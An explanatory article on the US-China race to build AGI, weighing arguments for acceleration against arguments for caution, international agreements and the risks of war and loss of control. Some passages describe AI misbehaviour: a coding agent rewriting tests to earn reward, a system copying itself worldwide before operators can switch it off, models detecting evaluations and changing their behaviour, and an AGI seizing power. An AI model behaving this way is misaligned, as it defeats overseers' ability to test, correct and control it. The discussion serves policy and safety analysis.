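# The race to AGI between the United States and China: caution, acceleration and impartial morality

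## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Several American companies and a few Chinese ones are trying to build it. Many American officials and company heads say that the United States must build it before China does, and many of them conclude that the country should hurry. Critics answer that a hurried race between two nuclear powers could end badly for everyone, including the winner.

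The call to hurry has official backing in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI, and in 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), collects statements like these and argues against them.

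### The terms

Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs. But the definition of AGI requires more than coding. An AGI could also do the work of the best trial lawyer, diagnostician and physicist without being rebuilt for each job. Many experts expect such a system within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

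Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. Some researchers expect it soon after AGI, because an AGI could do AI research and each generation of systems could help build a better one. They call this an intelligence explosion.

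Researchers use "superintelligence", written as one word, for something that nobody has built. Since September 2026, however, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, and the White House announced that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When an American official mentions an agreement on SI, it may therefore concern ordinary software.

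Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train systems with rewards, which only approximate what the developers want. For example, a coding agent rewarded when a program passes all its tests might rewrite the tests. An aligned system can still be harmful. A surveillance system that identifies a government's critics as instructed is aligned with that government.

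Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than any human government, determine what happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For example, a system might copy itself to computers around the world before its operators think of switching it off. It would not have to hate anybody to do this. Rendall and colleagues borrow Stephen Hawking's example of dam builders who flood an anthill without any malice toward the ants. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

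A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Amodei compares this to an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and he thinks a country three years behind in AI could be in the swordsmen's position. But Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI lead would be militarily decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, and the United States and China are both nuclear powers. If the technology spread gradually, as industrial machinery did, the leader might never gain such an advantage.

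Lock-in happens when a set of rulers or values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Every dictatorship so far has depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. A ruler with an AI police force would therefore not need to worry about such refusals.

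Two fears are behind most of the argument. One is that a government reaches AGI first, uses it to gain a decisive strategic advantage and makes its power permanent. The other is that developers rush and build a system they have not managed to align, and no government can control what follows. A policy that reduces one of these risks can increase the other.

### Three questions that public debate runs together

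"We have to beat China to AGI" combines at least three claims: that it matters who gets AGI first, that the reasons it matters are good ones, and that speeding up is the way to affect the result. People can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

Whether it matters who builds AGI first depends mostly on what one expects the technology to do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three camps in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. People in the "dominance" camp expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they assume the operators will be able to control the system. They therefore think almost everything depends on who is first. People in the "extinction" camp agree about the technology's speed and power but expect humanity to lose control of it. In their view, the builder's nationality matters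 very little, except that one builder might be more careful than another. People in the "replacement" camp expect AI to take over much human work without enabling anyone to conquer others, so being first would matter about as much as it does in other important industries.

Two people can agree that superintelligence is near and will be overwhelmingly powerful, yet disagree completely about China because they disagree about whether anyone will be able to control the technology. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge across the camps, which is sensible and also means that much of the dispute is about probabilities nobody knows how to measure.

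Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that a country should race if racing serves its own interests from the claim that it morally should race. On a cosmopolitan view of morality, the moral claim requires that the country's winning be much better for the world. The two claims need different evidence. Pointing out that a rival would hold it is nearly enough to show that a Chinese decisive advantage would be bad for Americans, but showing that an American one would be better for humanity requires comparing the two in a way that makes sense to a person in Jakarta or Nairobi who belongs to neither side.

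Real documents mix the two kinds of reason. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for keeping the United States and its allies ahead of China's ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The company is concerned about "risks to humanity" from any powerful authoritarian system that has frontier AI, the most advanced kind. It also wants to protect the national security of the United States and other democracies. A person can hold both reasons, but one can weaken without the other. If an American government began using AI to entrench itself, the universal reason for wanting America ahead would immediately weaken, while the national reason could remain just as strong.

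The universal version of the argument also has to distinguish the CCP from China and from Chinese people, as Anthropic explicitly does. Chinese citizens are among those who would have the most to lose from automated repression in China, so an argument made on everyone's behalf has to include them.

### Preventing a rival's lead is not the same as accelerating

That leaves speed. A lead is the gap between two dates, so a government can widen it by bringing its own country's date forward or by delaying its rival's. Suppose, using invented dates, that an American company would reach AGI in January 2030 and a Chinese one in January 2031. If the American company hurries and finishes six months early, its lead grows from twelve months to eighteen. If the Chinese company is delayed by six months instead, the lead is also eighteen months, and the American company keeps all the time it had for testing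 and alignment. If the Chinese company is delayed by a full year, the American company could spend six extra months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead.

Haste may also achieve less than it seems to, because the two dates are linked. Chinese developers can learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. A company that rushes out a better model therefore also gives its followers a better model to copy. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing, but may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is doing so.

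Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor is racing when its main motive in decisions about AI is to reach AGI before others. They infer that such an actor has two priorities, which are to avoid anything that slows its own development and to slow its competitors. Many people who favour racing want both, but a government can adopt the second without the first, and it has several ways to slow its competitors.

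A country can try to keep its rival from taking the lead by restricting what the rival needs. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, and Anthropic regards compute, the computing power used to train and run models, as the main thing holding Chinese laboratories back. A country can also guard its secrets, by making companies secure the files that contain their trained models and by acting against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In September 2026 Washington accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation; China rejects such charges. A third option is to seek an agreement under which both countries slow down or stop, provided that each can check what the other is doing, so that the rival doesn't take the lead in the meantime.

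Chip controls might push China to build its own supply chain sooner, though Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will catch up. China also sees the controls as a hostile act, which doesn't make an agreement easier to reach. However, these drawbacks are different from the risks of skipping safety tests.

Amodei's proposals show how far the two policies can be separated. He wants democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries. In the same essay, he wants the American government to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to have the power to block a release that fails. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Rules like these could delay his own company, Anthropic, which is still building frontier models and wants democracies to adopt AI faster. Anthropic argues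 that a close race would tempt companies to skip precautions, so a lead of one to two years would itself make caution easier.

Anthropic also objects to the word "race", which it says wrongly suggests a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race needs one, and they take it to be a decisive strategic advantage. The disagreement matters because losing a month to safety tests could be disastrous if such a finish line exists, but would only set a country back a month if the contest simply goes on.

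Conversely, someone who wants AGI early because it might cure diseases has a reason to accelerate but no particular reason to hold China back.

### Where things stand in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models, and most official estimates put the best Chinese ones some months behind. Chinese developers do especially well with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The head of Hugging Face, an American company, said in August that China was already winning in this area (The Straits Times, *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The two governments are competing while also holding talks. In September they agreed to discuss AI regularly, in what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the limits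 on China's access to advanced chips. Three days later Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, which Ng describes as warm (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

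### The main positions

Supporters of acceleration believe that AGI is close and that whoever holds it could dominate everyone else, so the United States should remove whatever slows its companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays are the best-known statement of this view, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

Advocates of caution think that haste makes war and loss of control more likely, and that either would hurt the winner like everyone else. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first, on its own and together with China, and to avoid provoking China into a race it does not yet seem to be running.

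Others want to prevent a CCP lead because they expect it to be worse for people everywhere, and they would do so mainly by keeping compute out of China. OscarD (2025), a forum writer who is not American, grants in *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* that life under such a future might be fairly comfortable, but expects it to miss most of what continued moral progress could achieve.

Some people reject the national framing altogether, either because they doubt that an American AGI would treat them better than a Chinese one or because they doubt the story of a race. The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (USG is the US government) finds no obvious reason to prefer either side. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that people and organisations tied to the United States created the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence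 almost entirely by themselves.

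## The case for reaching AGI before China

In June 2024, a former OpenAI researcher argued online that the United States must win a race for advanced AI. By July 2025, the idea was in the title of a White House plan. Its supporters disagree about what an American lead is for, who should build the technology, and what should happen to China afterwards.

### From an essay to a White House plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, in June 2024. He expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows about a year later, according to the forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In the essay on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of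 1991, in which an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He doesn't expect nuclear weapons to protect the country that is behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

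He fears that such power, with robotic soldiers and police, would let a dictator rule permanently. He says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a world that can still correct its mistakes. A person with no attachment to the United States could accept that reason. He admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions and that it might behave responsibly, but he thinks the history of such regimes makes it unwise to count on that.

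In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think China was ahead, or even trying very hard. He expected the CCP to "wake up" to AGI and then catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing from it. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the whole United States has. He also thought Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories, so his most urgent demand was for better security there.

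Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. He argues that a country could do this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He considers an early safety treaty with China "fanciful", because either side could gain so much by breaking it. But once America was clearly going to win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it agreed to rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

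This plan depends on the United States having a long lead and being willing to use it. The best Chinese models are only some months behind, so a six-month stop could use up most or all of the lead. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of mere months might be decisive, which would make it very hard for any president to give up those months.

In October 2024, Amodei proposed a less warlike approach in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with every country that supported it. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hopes that even the coalition's worst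 adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the contest.

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI by itself will favour democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He wants democracies to use their lead to get uncensored information and AI tools to people living under repressive governments. Aschenbrenner's bargain would leave the CCP alone inside China, but a Chinese leader might reasonably see Amodei's as a plan to remove the Party and so have less reason to accept it. The physicist Max Tegmark objected in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's own security interests. Amodei has written a much darker sequel, in which he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for such power, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

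The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made this case to Congress in November 2024. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, approved by all twelve members, put an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project at the top of its key recommendations. The commission asked Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which moves an order ahead of all others. Its definition of AGI was confused, because it covered systems "as good as or better than" people but also required them to beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence.

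Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Tong that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. The Obsolete Newsletter complained that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". By March 2026 the Commission was describing a broader contest. In *Two Loops* (2026) it warned that China's free, downloadable models and its factories strengthen each other, because cheap AI spreads through the factories and the factories produce real-world data. China could gain from this even if American models stayed better.

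The administration's version is also broader. At the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the plan's opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan compares this to winning the space race. In the announcement, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called victory "non-negotiable".

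Much of the plan concerns getting American businesses and agencies to use AI, and removing regulations that might slow its development. Vice President JD Vance had already warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*. But in the plan, whose text the policy archive AGORA reproduces, officials also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and they promised research on understanding and controlling AI systems. They also encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which would make little sense if those models were the secret weapons Aschenbrenner has in mind.

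By autumn 2026 American officials were talking mainly about keeping a lead they already had. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "we are leading China, and all others". In November Bessent told CNBC that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Such attacks are a reason to want good defensive software now, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. Bessent also saw no conflict between this competition and the two presidents' agreement on military AI.

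### Four assumptions

These people have different goals, but arguments for a race to AGI in particular share a structure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject these arguments, identify four assumptions behind them.

One assumption behind the case for reaching AGI first is that it will soon be technically feasible. If AGI were many decades away, gaining a few months today would hardly matter. Aschenbrenner suggested about 2027, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall and colleagues say that such estimates have fallen quickly since.

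Supporters also assume that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI and its competitors do not. AGI could do most or all human work, and large groups of AGI systems could speed up research and economic growth. The country that had them would become much richer and technologically superior, and could turn this into military power. This advantage depends both on the country controlling its AGI and on its rivals having none.

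The third assumption is that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage. Americans usually picture an authoritarian state that abolishes free elections and spreads its system across the world. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival able to dominate everyone would be a grave threat even if its plans were milder. Chinese officials could say the same about the United States, so an argument from national self-interest applies equally to both governments.

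Finally, the argument requires that some other country is racing or likely to race. If China had no plans to build AGI quickly, America could take its time. Aschenbrenner's version allows that China may not have started racing yet, because he expects it to start once AI's economic and military value becomes obvious. This makes his prediction hard to refute with evidence about what China is doing now.

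Anyone who accepts all four will tend to think that racing is America's better choice whatever China does. If China holds back, America wins, and if China races, America at least avoids losing.

### Why hurrying might be worth the risk

Many supporters of a race accept that AGI could be very dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give them three further arguments, each making haste look more attractive or less harmful.

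The most generous argument for reaching AGI first is that the benefits would arrive sooner. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of its development, and describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year. If he is even partly right, many people would die for each year of delay, most of them outside the United States and China. Someone who cares equally about everybody should take this seriously. However, people get these benefits only if developers manage to align AGI and its owners use it well. A catastrophe could prevent the cures that a year's delay would only postpone.

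A second argument is that alignment research needs the most advanced models. Researchers can't be sure that a method that works on a weak model will work on one smarter than they are. Capable models could also do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, though it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Google DeepMind also hopes to use AI to help people supervise AI. If safety research depends on more capable models, a general slowdown would slow it too.

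This is a good reason to let safety researchers use the best models, but a weaker reason to build the next model immediately, because a company could stop at a certain level of capability and use its existing models for alignment research for six months. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to do roughly this.

The remaining argument is that a small lead could become a large one once AI speeds up AI research. Say two laboratories are six months apart, and each works four times as fast once its AI can do most of the research. In the six months before the follower reaches that point, the leader does research that would have taken two years at the old pace, so the gap quadruples. If each new model speeds up the work further, the gap keeps growing.

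Amodei is less convinced by this than Aschenbrenner is. In a note to his essay, he predicts that AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than many people imagine, because intelligence has diminishing returns. For example, an AI scientist may still have to wait for a slow experiment to finish. The leader's advantage would also shrink if the follower stole its methods.

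### Would a faster passage be more peaceful?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that reaching AGI quickly could make war less likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, she describes the long "pre-AGI zone" as the most dangerous time, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are.

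Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. When a country arms itself for defence, its neighbours can't be sure that it won't attack, so they arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI may be harder to judge than nuclear weapons, because satellite photographs can't show how good a model is the way they show missile silos.

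Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Before imposing a blockade, a government could use it to estimate how the other side would react and whether the conflict might spread. If rival governments ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread each other. She imagines governments and companies keeping their own systems, rather than sharing one under the United Nations, and agreeing on common ways to test them and present the results.

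All this requires openness, and Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and information about computing power, even when companies keep their code secret. She admits that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also admits that leaders could trust a mistaken forecast and end up in the war they wanted to avoid.

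Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and rejects the idea of it as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first. A race makes the openness her argument depends on less likely, because a government that expects the winner to dominate the world has good reason to hide what it can do. Her argument therefore supports developing AGI quickly, but it gives America no particular reason to beat China.

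Her argument also depends on her expectation that full AGI will take another 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long and dangerous wait that acceleration could shorten. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is nearly right, acceleration could shorten the wait only a little, and he thinks the speed itself is the danger. Reaching AGI might not end the uncertainty either, because governments would immediately start to wonder who was closest to superintelligence.

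### What the case cannot do without

The case for accepting serious risks to win the race depends above all on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that without one, the loser might catch up. Being first would then hardly be worth risking a catastrophe. The claim that security depends on who holds the advantage is much easier to defend.

The argument also depends on AGI being fairly close and on a rival being able to reach it at about the same time. It does not require China to be racing already, but if China would race only in response to the United States, an American race would create the danger used to justify it.

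The most easily overlooked assumption is that the winner will control the AGI it builds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful United States has a 60 percent chance of finishing before China and a 90 percent chance of controlling its AGI. It then has a 54 percent chance of doing both. If hurrying raises the chance of finishing first to 80 percent but lowers the chance of control to 65 percent, the chance of doing both falls to 52 percent. Hurrying halves the chance that China finishes first, from 40 percent to 20, but raises the chance that America finishes first with an AGI nobody controls from 6 percent to 28. If the loss of control were small enough, hurrying would instead raise the chance of doing both. Supporters of a race therefore have to show both that speed helps America win and that it does little damage to safety.

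## The case that racing makes every country less safe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is bad for the country that races, even if it wins and cares about nobody else. They appeal to national self-interest because an American official could agree that the race is bad for humanity and still think that America has to take part. For much of the argument, they also grant the four assumptions behind the race, including that AGI would let its owner dominate the world.

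They model the situation as a game in which two countries each choose to race or hold back, and they score every outcome for each country. The scores rank the outcomes, so a 4 is better than a 3, but the size of the gap means little. They start with scores that a supporter of racing would accept, then change them three times. When only one country races, it gets the score under "racing alone" and its rival gets the score under "holding back alone".

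| Version | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 2 each |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |

The usual case for racing treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, America gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is America's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever China does. China can reason in the same way, so both countries race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

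### Why the winner might not be safe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they think AGI brings five such risks:

- An AGI with goals of its own takes power from people.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes damage one part of society after another until they all fail together.
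- Governments and companies hand more and more decisions to obedient AI systems, because their competitors are doing so, until people no longer steer anything important.

Solving the alignment problem would remove only the risk of an AGI with goals of its own. The dangers also continue after somebody builds the first AGI, because a country might control that system and lose control of a stronger one five years later.

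A supporter of racing can answer that most of these dangers will exist anyway if China goes ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede this but reply that America's behaviour affects whether China races.

They also argue that some safeguards can't be rushed. A treaty that reassures the loser of a race enough to stop it from attacking would have to be negotiated, and legislatures would have to debate laws against misuse. A crash programme leaves little time for either, and keeping it secret prevents public debate. AI might speed up some of this work, since there is evidence that language models can help groups find common ground, but drafting a treaty faster doesn't give either government a reason to trust the other.

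Their argument about safety research uses a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It compares the highest level of capability that a developer could handle safely with the highest level it has built. Safety research raises the first, and ordinary development raises the second. Tests show how close the two levels are. If they show that the next model would be too capable to handle safely, the developer has to stop, and a developer that refuses to stop gains very little from the tests. Much of today's safety research consists of tests like these.

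The tests are also getting harder to trust. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often detect a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing gives alignment researchers less time with each model. They are replying to supporters of a race, who say that these researchers need the most capable models. If racing doubles the pace of development, each model is the newest for half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study it and use it in their own work before a stronger one replaces it. With slower development, they would get the same models and have longer with each.

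The best accelerationist answer is Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a long lead to pause for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes a government that wants to use its lead this way, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Leaders who had refused for years to slow down would also have to break that habit just when they were closest to winning.

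These arguments lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1. That makes the dilemma worse, but it isn't enough to show that a country shouldn't race, because America still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races.

The result would change if mutual racing scored below zero, because a country would then do better to hold back even against a racing rival. Someone who thinks human extinction is much worse than Chinese domination might well score it that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility in a note but set it aside, so their conclusion has to rest on other arguments.

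### War before anyone wins

Rendall and colleagues describe three kinds of danger in a race. The United States could lose, since at most one country can win. The race could also start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI it builds. They consider loss of control the worst danger, but war could come years earlier.

If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence could disable their nuclear weapons, they would see the American project as a threat to China's survival. They would then have a reason to attack it before completion, perhaps with cyberattacks or with conventional missiles aimed at data centres. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that America could avoid this risk in only three ways, none of which supports racing. China might fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and America would have no need to. America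 might keep its project secret, but this is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centres and so much electricity. Or China might not attack because it thinks it has a good chance of winning, but then the race is close, and America no longer has the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time to work on safety.

Spying creates a similar problem, because the American project helps China keep up if China can steal American models, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

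Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power over computer programs that look harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion might frighten a rival even more. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which China and the United States could already fight about, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

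A war could also begin without anyone planning to stop an AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways military AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Swarms of autonomous weapons could quickly destroy command centres, and better intelligence could reveal where submarines and warheads are. Governments that feared this would have to react to ambiguous warnings within minutes, and some might let machines decide. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a nuclear launch, and think weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to copy it.

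Each side could also misjudge the other's AI, so both might enter a crisis expecting to win.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence. According to the editors' summary of his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he does not expect AGI to provide a reliable first strike that destroys all of a rival's weapons, or a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never rehearse such an operation in the real world. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country with a massive lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

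If Fearon is right, America has less to gain from winning the race and China has less reason to attack the leader. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a government might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to make its nuclear weapons useless. Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified fears could make both sides quick to fire in a crisis. They are also less confident than Fearon about what a superintelligence could do, and compare people guessing at its methods to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

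An accelerationist can reply that a Chinese project would create the same danger. If America held back alone, it might have to choose between attacking China's data centres and accepting whatever China did with its lead. This is a good reason not to ignore a Chinese project, but a weaker reason to start an American one before China has begun, because the American project might itself convince Chinese leaders that they are in danger.

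### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have so far granted that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, but they then question this. Suppose we number the levels of AI capability. Supporters of racing seem to imagine that at some level a country could dominate any rival, even one a single level behind. But a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 and not one at level 29. In that case, reaching AGI a few months early would achieve very little, and the important question would be whether any country could get far enough ahead.

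Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt it. Improving the best models by adding computing power and data may get harder and harder, while followers can catch up through distillation or by stealing the leader's model. In 2025, security assessors generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means being able to resist the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A country that was falling behind and couldn't steal the model might sabotage the leader's data centres instead. A better model also doesn't immediately produce a better army, because the country still has to manufacture drones, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

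Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the usual answer that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one before followers can react. They also accept that the companies may use AI to improve their security. But a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and an intelligence explosion makes it more likely that nobody controls it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, because if progress were gradual, rivals would keep up or would see the danger coming and intervene. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, so the winner is most likely to lose control in the same future where coming first would be most valuable. An accelerationist can accept this and still prefer an American attempt to a Chinese one, but can no longer assume that a large American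 advantage would come with a well-controlled American system.

Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If China holds back, America now gets 3 whether it races or not. If China races, America still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so an American president with any doubt that China would hold back would still race.

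### From a dilemma to a problem of trust

The answer finally changes when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that two countries that cooperate can not only avoid a race but also share safety research, agree on tests, check that the other side is keeping its promises, and lower the risk of war. Threats to sabotage a dangerous project might also slow both sides down, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether such threats are wise.

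If China holds back, America now gets 5 by doing the same and only 3 by racing. If China races, America should still race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, and neither wants to wait for the stag while the other goes after a hare. If we treat the scores as real quantities, which their inventors warn against, America should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that China will too is more than one in three.

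Their conclusion also rests on a point that the scores leave out. America can influence China's choice, which the game treats as something America can only guess at. By racing, America gives China a reason to race and may persuade Chinese leaders that mutual restraint is hopeless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think this situation is unrealistic.

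Katzke and Futerman had already described the race as a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. They score mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1, and their text implies that a country racing alone gets 2 while its rival gets 0. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too. The worse a race is compared with restraint, the less certain each side has to be of the other's restraint, so they argue that inspections would not need to be perfect.

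They also explain why a government that understood all the risks might go ahead anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it considers that just as bad as losing control, whether or not China can control its system. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. It would stop if an agreement with inspections brought the Chinese risk down to 5 percent, or if it thought extinction was much worse than defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton took the latter view when scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

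Accelerationists have a strong reply. The score of 5 assumes that the two governments can reach an agreement and check it, which Aschenbrenner doubts. And in all four versions, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a good argument for seeking an agreement and for not provoking China, but they haven't shown that America should stop alone while China continues.

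### How competition wears down caution

The worry that racing makes everyone less safe predates the current rivalry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a powerful AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, builds on that model. In both, taking precautions slows a side down, and the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone depends on the winner's precautions.

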